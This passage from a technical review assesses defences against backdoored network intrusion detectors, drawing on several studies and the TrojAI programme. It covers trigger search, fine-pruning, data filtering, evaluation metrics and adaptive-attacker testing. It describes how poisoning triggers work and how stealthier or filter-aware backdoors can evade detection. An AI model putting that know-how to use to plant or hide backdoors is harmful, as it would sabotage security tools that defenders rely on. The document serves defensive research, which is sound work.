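Spelter and colleagues can begin their feature-by-feature search without data that contains the trigger. For each feature, they record the smallest change δ that makes a chosen share of malicious flows, such as 80%, pass as benign. They try three kinds of change: adding the same amount to every flow's value, replacing the value with a fixed one, and replacing it with a value drawn from benign traffic.

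Because clean models are often sensitive to some features too, the team runs the same search on the baseline model described earlier, which it trains to imitate the suspect one. For each feature, it then calculates how far the two models differ in δ and in the highest attack success rate. Each difference is divided by the largest one found for any feature, which gives two numbers, D and A, between 0 and 1. The feature's score is

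score = (D + A + √(D² + A²)) / 3,

with a maximum of about 1.14.

The method worked well when the team had poisoned the flow's duration. That feature scored 1.070, and the next one 0.667. The result was less clear when they had poisoned the total waiting time between packets travelling back to the sender:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Packets per second, backward | 0.914 |
| Total time between packets, backward (poisoned) | 0.889 |
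| Longest time between packets, backward | 0.667 |
| Spread of times between packets, backward | 0.647 |

Spelter and colleagues write that the poisoned feature ranks second "with a clear margin". It scored well above the features ranked below it but close to the top-ranked feature, and a defender who repaired the top-ranked feature would have chosen the wrong one. The top two features both describe the timing of the same packets, which may explain their similar scores. It would be safer to investigate every high-scoring feature, along with any closely related ones.

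A defender who has found the trigger can remove matching samples from the training data and retrain, or repair the model by fine-pruning. Spelter and colleagues describe both but give repair results only for fine-pruning. They compare each neuron's activity on inputs with and without the suspected trigger, remove the neurons that react most strongly until the attack stops working, and then fine-tune the model on new clean data. For attacks that guess passwords by brute force, the attack success rates were:

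| Share of training data poisoned | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

The paper's main claim is that poisoning 0.001% of the data is enough for an effective backdoor. In this experiment, that amount let only 28% of triggered attacks through, but the threat is still serious because doubling it to 0.002% let 79% through. When the team poisoned two packet-rate features together, the success rate was close to 100% even at the lowest levels tested.

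The repair mostly worked, but at a poisoning level of 0.005% about a quarter of triggered attacks still got through. This was the lowest level at which the original backdoor always succeeded, and the paper doesn't explain why the repair was weaker there. A defender doesn't know the poisoning level, so can't tell in advance whether the repair will be this weak on their model. The only check is to add the suspected trigger to malicious flows after the repair and count how many pass, which again depends on having found the right trigger.

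Fine-pruning worked for Spelter and colleagues but not for Bachl and colleagues, perhaps because Spelter's team removed neurons that reacted to a known trigger, while Bachl's removed neurons that were idle on clean data. The datasets and triggers also differed, so this comparison isn't conclusive. TrojAI's results are another reason for caution about pruning without knowing the trigger. On street-sign classifiers, simple weight pruning still left 24% of triggered attacks working, with accuracy on clean data at 71% for poisoned models and 51% for unpoisoned ones.

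### Making the model forget everything

TrojAI participants developed selective amnesia, a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. It retrains the model on deliberately wrong labels until the model loses both its normal function and the backdoor, then restores the normal function by training on a small clean dataset. In its developers' tests, it outperformed earlier methods on images and text.

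Severi and colleagues tested this method against their own clean-label attack on a neural network that detects botnet traffic. It failed to stop the attack when the clean data amounted to 1% of the training set. With 5%, it reduced the attack success rate from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't remove the backdoor entirely. The method was designed for many classes, where there are several possible wrong labels. With two classes, the only wrong label is the opposite one, so the model may just learn to swap the two labels, which might be easier to undo than real forgetting.

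### Filtering the data before retraining

An owner who still has the training data can try to remove the poison and train a new model. The methods that image researchers use for this did badly on botnet data. Severi and colleagues tested spectral signatures, a method that looks for samples that cause unusual activity inside the network, on a training set with 714 poisoned samples, 0.5% of the total. The 1,000 samples it ranked as most suspicious included an average of 4.8 poisoned ones, while a random 1,000 would contain about five.

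They then built a filter that uses what is known about clean-label attacks. All the poison is in samples labelled benign, and effective triggers tend to use features that strongly influence the verdict. The filter works as follows:

1. Train a simple decision tree and keep only the most influential features. The experiments reduced about 1,100 features to four.
2. Group the benign samples by these features. Poisoned samples share a pattern, so they should end up in a few groups.
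3. Assume that the largest group is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious samples.
4. Measure this model's error on each remaining group, add the groups with the lowest error to the clean set, and train again.
5. Stop when the clean set includes 80% of the groups. Discard the rest, or "patch" them by overwriting their most influential features with values from clean samples.

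The next table shows the results for a detector built from decision trees, with the more conspicuous of two trigger types.

| Share poisoned | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, groups discarded | Attack success, groups patched | F1, discarded | F1, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 86% | 6% | 11% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 88% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
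| 2% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 11% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

These are good results for a method that needs no trusted data. Discarding samples stops more attacks than patching them, but it can remove rare kinds of legitimate traffic, and its F1 score varies more. Patching keeps the samples but, for most poisoning levels, lets through about one in ten triggered attacks.

The neural network performed much worse than the decision trees after filtering. Its F1 score was between 0.46 and 0.65, compared with 0.93 for the unpoisoned network in the team's 2023 experiments on the same botnet. Its false positive rate was between 0.8% and 1.6%, compared with at most 0.2% for the decision trees. The paper's claim of minimal impact on the model therefore applies only to the decision trees. An owner with a neural network might get better results by filtering the data and training a tree-based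 detector on what is left.

A second, stealthier trigger imitated the normal dependencies in traffic. Between 31% and 65% of its poisoned samples passed the filter for the tree-based detector. Severi and colleagues consider this tolerable because the trigger is also less effective, but they acknowledge that an informed attacker could choose less influential features, use several triggers, or place some of the poison in the largest group. The last option is particularly worrying because the filter never checks that group.

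Other methods compare or combine several models trained on different parts of the data. Nested Training uses such an ensemble to clean the data for traffic and malware detectors, but Severi and colleagues report that it takes a lot of computation and makes the final model less accurate. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. One poisoned sample can affect only one vote, so it is possible to prove that a small number of poisoned samples cannot change a given prediction. But the guarantee is weak. With 250 parts on a standard image dataset, it covered half of the images against up to nine inserted or deleted samples. Poisoning 0.1% of a training set the size of Ariffin's would involve about 683 samples. Security datasets also often contain too few malicious samples to divide among hundreds of models.

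### When the data is missing, or was never the problem

Filtering requires the original training data, and it finds nothing if the attacker poisoned the model by altering the training code or changing the weights directly. The other methods depend less on that data.

| Method | If the original data is gone | If the poison never passed through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Works if comparison models are available | May work if the comparison models include similar tampering |
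| Trigger inversion | Works with other samples of traffic | May work, since the trigger still changes verdicts |
| Høyheim and colleagues' grouping and repair | Needs triggered traffic from another source | Needs triggered traffic, and untested on edited weights |
| Spelter and colleagues' search and fine-pruning | Works with a small vetted dataset | Untested |
| Filtering and retraining | Impossible | The filter removes no poison, but retraining may still help |

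Retraining can help if someone edited the model's weights, because a new model doesn't inherit those edits. The owner has to start from random weights, since fine-tuning the suspect model may preserve the backdoor. If a training library or a manipulated source of random numbers caused the problem, the owner must replace it before retraining.

A company that has lost its training data can collect new traffic, but it has to get the labels from a source other than the old detector, such as analysts, a signature-based detector or traffic generated on machines whose activity the company controls. A backdoored detector would label attacks containing the trigger as benign, and the new model would learn the backdoor from those labels even if the rest of the training process was clean.

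## How should a detection method be tested under this threat model?

Researchers who test a defence usually know what the trigger looks like and which unfamiliar traffic will appear, because they planted the backdoor and chose the traffic. A real defender knows neither, so in a sound test the researchers withhold this information from the defence and from the people who adjust its settings.

### The test, step by step

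Researchers first train clean and poisoned intrusion detectors that are otherwise as alike as possible. They need several of each, with different random starting weights, because results vary between runs. If the clean models came from one training procedure and the poisoned ones from another, a detection method could score well just by recognising the procedure.

They then confirm that each backdoor works by adding the trigger to malicious samples and comparing how many pass the poisoned model with how many pass a clean one. If 80% pass the poisoned model but 60% also pass the clean one, most of the effect comes from altering the sample rather than from the backdoor. Testing patterns that should do nothing also helps. Reese and colleagues describe image models in which the trigger was supposed to work on only one kind of object. To teach the models this combination, TrojAI's test team also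 trained them on correctly labelled images of other objects with the same trigger. For an intrusion detector, a similar check would use a copy of the trigger with one value changed.

Samples with the trigger must also remain valid. Changing a number in a table of features is easy, but an attacker has to send packets that produce that number. For TrojAI's PDF round, the test team used a tool to check that each altered list of features still corresponded to a valid document, and discarded the samples that failed. In the Android round, the team restricted triggers to the hardware and permission entries in an app's manifest, which are easy to edit in a real app. For botnet traffic, the team built a program to find which payload bytes were safe to change.

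Spelter and colleagues describe no such check. Some of their triggers change a single flow statistic, such as duration. But a flow's packets per second equal its packet count divided by its duration, so changing only the duration makes the record inconsistent. A real attacker would have to change several features together, which could make the backdoor easier or harder to find.

Researchers can imitate drift by holding out whole applications. If they divide Gmail sessions at random between training and test data, the model learns what Gmail looks like before the test, so every Gmail session has to stay out of the training data, the reference set and the data used to set thresholds. They should repeat the test with other applications, both benign and malicious. Holding out applications imitates only the arrival of new software. To imitate changes in existing applications, researchers need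 to train on older traffic and test on newer traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "temporal snooping" for experiments that ignore this order and so let a model learn from traffic recorded after the test traffic.

A detection threshold should be chosen on separate data from the data used to test it. Arp and colleagues warn that setting a threshold on the test data easily produces overly optimistic results, and that real traffic is so diverse that an operator may be unable to reproduce the same balance of detections and false alarms. Yudin and colleagues found their best thresholds on the same models they evaluated. They could have picked the threshold using the five models with Skype, Shifu or Tinba held out, then tested it on the three with Gmail held out.

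Finally, the researchers run the defence on the clean models and report those results separately. The feature ranking by Spelter and colleagues shows why this matters. Because it scales each difference by the largest one found, some feature always gets the maximum value of 1, and its total score is at least

(1 + 0 + √(1² + 0²)) / 3 = 0.667,

even if nobody has poisoned the model. The ranking can suggest where to look for a trigger, but a high score doesn't show that there is one. Spelter and colleagues don't report the final scores that a clean model would get.

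### How TrojAI kept its test models hidden

TrojAI ran the largest test of this kind. Across the programme, its test team created 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and separate research teams wrote programs to inspect them. Each detection round began with a public set of training models, but the test models stayed on computers run by NIST. Most rounds also had a hidden holdout set.

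Teams could submit a program about every 12 hours and see its score on the test models. With enough attempts, a team could adapt its program to those models without seeing them. The holdout set was meant to reveal this, because such a program would do noticeably worse on models that hadn't contributed to its earlier scores.

The programs ran without help from their developers. NIST withheld the test models from the teams, who might otherwise have solved individual cases by hand. Official entries also had to include software for retraining the inspection method on a new collection of models, so that the method would remain usable after the round.

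This design suits automatic methods, but the method of Høyheim and colleagues relies on an analyst's judgement. To test it blind, researchers would give analysts a mixture of clean and poisoned detectors without telling them which are poisoned, then record the analysts' verdicts and how long they took.

The programme also reduced the number of training models over time, to encourage methods that need few examples.

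| TrojAI round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Botnet traffic, March 2024 | 384 | 48 | 48 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

The second botnet round is an exception to the trend.

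### From cross-entropy to the area under the curve

An inspection program gives the probability p that a model is poisoned. TrojAI first scored these answers by cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one. For a clean model, an answer of 0.5 costs 0.69, an answer of 0.9 costs 2.30, and an answer of 0.999 costs 6.91. The target in the early rounds was an average of 0.345, about half the cost of always answering 0.5.

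Early programs often gave probabilities that were on the correct side of 0.5 but poorly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting these probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, so that a single confident mistake wouldn't ruin their score. TrojAI therefore made the area under the ROC curve (AUC) its main measure, because AUC depends only on whether poisoned models get higher scores than clean ones.

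The AUC measures only how well a program ranks poisoned models above clean ones. If a program gives every clean model a 0.6 probability of being poisoned and every poisoned model 0.9, its AUC is 1, but a buyer who rejects everything above 0.5 would reject every clean model. Someone with a single suspect detector has no other models to rank it against, so they need a probability or threshold they can interpret without a comparison. A good test therefore reports both the AUC and the error rates at a threshold chosen in advance.

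### The fidelity score for repairs

A repair should stop the backdoor without making the model worse at its job. TrojAI combined the two aims in one score:

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × [accuracy after / accuracy before],

where ASR is the attack success rate and accuracy means clean accuracy. For a model that was never poisoned, the first factor is set to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts.

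The one-feature experiment by Høyheim and colleagues provides a worked example. Before the repair, 94.81% of malicious flows with the trigger passed as benign, and afterwards 9.09% did. Accuracy went from 99.29% to 99.30%:

fidelity = [(94.81 − 9.09) / 94.81] × [99.30 / 99.29] ≈ 0.90.

After the repair, the trigger no longer gave an attacker any advantage, because the model missed 9.09% of malicious flows even without it. The attack success rate wrongly suggests that a tenth of the backdoor remained. Subtracting the miss rate on untriggered attacks would correct it.

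Fidelity also falls only slightly when a repair causes many more false alarms. If a repair raised the false positive rate from 0.5% to 2.5% on data that is 98% benign, analysts would have five times as many false alarms, but accuracy would fall by only about two percentage points and fidelity by about 2%.

### Inspection programs that overfitted

To test whether the inspection programs had learned general signs of a backdoor, Reese and colleagues ran the programs from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's programs for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's later programs did better. Those it wrote for the February 2021 round also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December 2020 models.

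Some programs had memorised their training models. In the February 2021 round, three early entries from one team scored very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next entry did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. In the examples Reese and colleagues examined, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have helped teams adapt to the test models.

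A later analysis found that many of the programs stayed accurate across different network architectures and training datasets, but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. A company that buys a detector is unlikely to know most of these details. Even a programme of TrojAI's size could test only a few combinations. In the February 2021 round, the settings the analysts considered allowed about 900 million different models, and they had around 300.

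### Clean models that look poisoned

Some patterns act like a trigger although nobody planted them, and Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities. They can arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. The test team tried to limit the resulting false alarms by training accurate models that were harder to fool with small changes to the input, but this only partly worked.

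To find clean models that might contain such patterns, analysts took the best program from each team and identified the clean models that at least half of these programs had misjudged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. If five programs each misjudged 10% of clean models independently, three or more would misjudge a given model less than 1% of the time. The larger overlap suggests that something about these models misled the programs.

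Reese and colleagues caution that they have not established what caused the misjudgments, or even confirmed that these models contain natural vulnerabilities. In one round, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets. In several rounds, the misjudged models had also received more training meant to make them harder to fool.

A separate experiment searched for small patches that changed image classifiers' predictions. The patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, although a few poisoned models were much easier to fool than any clean one. Finding a pattern that changes a model's predictions is therefore weak evidence that someone planted it.

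For intrusion detectors, a test should include clean models with known shortcuts, such as reliance on the time-to-live values discussed earlier. It should separately count alarms caused by planted triggers, alarms caused by natural shortcuts, and meaningless alarms. A defender may want to know about a natural shortcut, but would be wrong to accuse a supplier of sabotage because of it.

### Weak backdoors

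Most tests use backdoors that nearly always work, but an attacker may accept a less reliable one. If a trigger works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. Repeated attempts are risky against an intrusion detector because the failed ones raise alerts, but this approach could still work on a network where analysts ignore most alerts.

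Reese and colleagues tested existing inspection programs on language models with weaker backdoors than the official test sets contained, and got mixed results:

| | Question-answering models | General language models |
|---|---|---|
| Required backdoor score in the official test | above 0.75 | above 95% |
| Weaker backdoors in the new test | mostly 0.1 to 0.4 | below 95% |
| Programs tested | every entry submitted by March 2024 | each team's best entry |
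| Effect on the AUC | median fall of less than 0.05 | from 1.0 to about 0.5 in the worst case |

The scores in the first column are F1 scores for the behaviour the attacker wanted. The second comparison used only 12 models with weaker backdoors, so its exact figures are uncertain, but it still suggests that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weaker ones. By that comparison's 95% standard, all the poisoned detectors that Yudin and colleagues tested would count as weak, since the attack succeeded 59% to 86% of the time.

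### Why the second botnet round randomised addresses

TrojAI's botnet detectors read the first 784 bytes of each session, including packet headers. The headers contain the IP addresses of the two machines and the MAC addresses that identify network hardware. If most of a dataset's malicious traffic comes from a few machines, a model can score well by recognising those machines. Arp and colleagues give almost the same example, in which a detector learns a range of IP addresses instead of the attacks that came from it.

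Arp and colleagues also measured the effect of a similar shortcut in Android malware detection, where researchers often combine harmless apps from Google's store with malicious ones from other stores. When the team took both kinds from Google's store, one well-known method's detection rate fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. With the mixed data, the method had partly learned to tell the stores apart, and the web address of Google's store was one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app.

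In the second botnet round, the test team randomised the MAC and IP addresses in every packet so that models could not overfit to them. Such overfitting affects backdoor research as well as accuracy, because an address that a model has learned to treat as harmless acts as a natural trigger. An inspection program that finds this trigger will appear to have raised a false alarm.

Addresses can also distort a drift test. A held-out application may differ from the training data in its addresses as well as its behaviour, and a filter could react to either. Yudin and colleagues used the same public dataset and don't mention randomising addresses, so unfamiliar addresses may have contributed to the large changes they measured for Gmail. Repeating their experiment with randomised addresses would show whether they did.

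The two TrojAI rounds can't show how much randomising the addresses mattered, because the second round also had eight times as many training models. A clean comparison would change only the addresses.

### Ten attacks among a million flows

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, ten of which carry the trigger. A filter detects 96% of triggered flows and wrongly rejects 1% of the others:

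true alarms = 0.96 × 10 = 9.6

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one alarm in 1,040 is real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take 167 hours a day, or 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. This filter still gets excellent scores on most of the usual measures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% |
| Area under the ROC curve | at least 0.95 |
| Detection rate minus false positive rate | 95 points |
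| Precision, if half of the test flows carry the trigger | 99.0% |
| Precision on the real traffic | 0.1% |
| F1 score on the real traffic | 0.002 |

Accuracy can be high even when many alarms are false, because almost all flows are clean. The ROC curve and the score Yudin and colleagues use to choose a threshold are based on error rates calculated separately for clean flows and attacks, so neither reflects how rare attacks are. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, shows the problem only if the test contains a realistic share of attacks or the researchers recalculate it for one.

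For this kind of work, Arp and colleagues recommend precision-recall curves, and ROC curves cut off at the highest false positive rate that analysts could handle. They also surveyed the researchers who wrote the 30 security papers they reviewed, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that researchers in the field commonly neglect the base rate, meaning how rare attacks are.

For half of this filter's alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000. If a filter raises no false alarms on n independent clean flows, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To demonstrate a rate of one in 100,000, researchers would need roughly 300,000 clean flows without a single false alarm. Each average in Yudin and colleagues' plots is based on 50 samples of one application, and even zero false alarms in 50 samples would be compatible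 with a false positive rate of almost 6%.

The workload may be lighter because false alarms tend to cluster. If 8,000 of the 10,000 come from one backup program, an analyst can deal with them together. A test should therefore report both the number of false alarms and the number of applications that caused them. However, an analyst who dismisses alarms as a group would miss an attacker who imitates the backup program.

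The same arithmetic applies to inspecting models. About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned. If only 1% of the detectors on the market were poisoned, and an inspection program caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones, only about 8% of the models it flagged would be poisoned.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

As the minimax example showed, a method's success against one fixed attack is little evidence that it will stop others. Reese and colleagues describe a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic in which adaptive attacks easily break defences built on rules of thumb. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adaptive attacker in most cases and giving that attacker full knowledge of the system where possible. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), researchers have spent a decade working out how to make tests against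 adaptive attackers meaningful.

The defenders first fix their method and all its settings. A separate team then receives the complete description and the code, and designs backdoors to evade the method. Only the defence's random choices stay secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacking team needs enough time to try several different ideas, and the defenders report the worst result instead of the average. If they improve the defence afterwards, the attacking team tries again.

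The test must also limit the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues criticise studies in which an attacker can try any number of inputs against a detector without anyone noticing. Researchers should state how many attempts the attacker gets, what share of the training data the attacker can change and what the attacker's traffic must still achieve, because the attacker wins trivially without such limits and loses trivially if they are very tight.

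To evade the filter, an adaptive attacker usually has to accept a backdoor that fools the model less often, so a test should report the share of attacks that get past both the model and the filter, not only the share of triggered flows the filter catches. Suppose a standard backdoor fools the model 80% of the time, and the filter catches 90% of the flows that do so. Then 8% of attacks get through. A backdoor designed around the filter might fool the model only 30% of the time, but if the filter catches just 40% of those flows, 18% of attacks get through. That is more than twice as many, even though the second backdoor has a lower attack success rate as usually measured.

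When the attacking team fails, the defence may be strong or the team may not have tried hard enough. Testers can check by weakening the defence, for example by revealing its random choices, and seeing whether the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty.

Certified defences offer as evidence a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. Reese and colleagues consider them a promising alternative to rules of thumb. The evidence then depends on the limits rather than on the choice of attack, so researchers have to justify those limits for real traffic.

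### How the published studies measure up

Three recent studies proposed defences specifically for intrusion detectors that may already be poisoned. TrojAI's botnet rounds are included for comparison.

| Study | Poisoned models | Data | Who planted the backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudin and colleagues | 8 network and 4 Android models | Public botnet traffic; Android apps from 2015 and 2016 | The same researchers |
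| Høyheim and colleagues | 2 | One synthetic dataset | The same researchers |
| Spelter and colleagues | Many variants of one network design | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public benchmark | The same researchers |
| TrojAI botnet rounds | About half of 96 hidden models per round | The same botnet traffic as Yudin and colleagues | A separate test team |

None of the three studies reports an attack designed to evade its defence, or shows how its complete method performs on a range of clean models. They provide evidence that a defence can work, but little information on how often it does.

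Yudin and colleagues had only 12 network models and excluded those with an attack success rate below 75%. That cutoff is reasonable for studying serious backdoors, but keeping all 12 models and plotting the filter's results against attack success rate would have been more informative, because TrojAI's experiments suggest that weaker backdoors can be harder to find.

TrojAI was also selective. It set aside 28,235 models, more than it used, because they missed its accuracy criteria or were surplus. The Android round alone had 5,469 of these, compared with 360 models in its official sets. Researchers could use such models to study weak backdoors, as Reese and colleagues did for language models.

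Researchers who plant the backdoors used to test their own defence can favour their method without intending to, because they know roughly how large the trigger is, which features it uses and what would count as success. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that an outside party should plant the backdoor in future experiments. Two research groups could do this with little effort by exchanging sets of models and withholding the details of any backdoors until both had finished testing.

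Arp and colleagues recommend comparing any complex method with a simple one. In the dataset used by Høyheim and colleagues, every flow had a maximum TTL between 62 and 64, and the trigger set it to 66. A rule that flagged values never seen in normal traffic would have found this trigger without examining the model's internals.

Old data can show whether a detection method works at all, but it is weak evidence of how often the method will raise false alarms on today's applications. The botnet dataset dates from 2016, and both TrojAI and Yudin and colleagues were still using it in 2024. TrojAI's Android round used apps from 2010 to 2012. Researchers also gradually learn the peculiarities of well-known datasets and design methods that suit them. Arp and colleagues therefore advise adding experiments on newer data.

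How researchers divide the data can also cause problems. The synthetic dataset that Høyheim and colleagues used contains eight slightly different simulations of the same attack. They combined the simulations before making the training and test sets, so the two sets may contain very similar flows. Holding out whole simulations would be a harder test. Their published counts of malicious and benign flows also add up to 15,359 more than the stated total. The difference is under 1% and probably doesn't affect the results, but it makes the experiment harder to reproduce exactly.

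Labels are another weak point. The rule that Yudin and colleagues used to label Android apps does not cover the ambiguous cases, those that one to three antivirus engines flagged. Arp and colleagues warn against removing uncertain samples from test data, because a deployed detector has to judge those too.

These faults are typical of the wider field. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem, and 73% relied at least partly on information that would not be available in practice. More than half had an unsuitable threat model, tested only in the laboratory, or used misleading performance measures. The papers discussed only 22% of the mistakes found in them.

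### A checklist for judging a paper

1. Did the researchers run the complete defence on clean models, and how many false alarms or new errors did it cause?
2. Could an attacker produce the trigger with real packets or files?
3. Did whole applications, and later traffic, stay out of both training and threshold setting?
4. How many backdoors did the researchers discard, and why?
5. Did someone other than the defence's authors plant the backdoors?
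6. What would the precision be with ten attacks in a million flows?
7. Did anyone who knew the defence try to get past it?
8. Would a simple rule have caught the same trigger?
9. How old is the traffic, and could a model score well on it by recognising addresses or other accidents of the recording?
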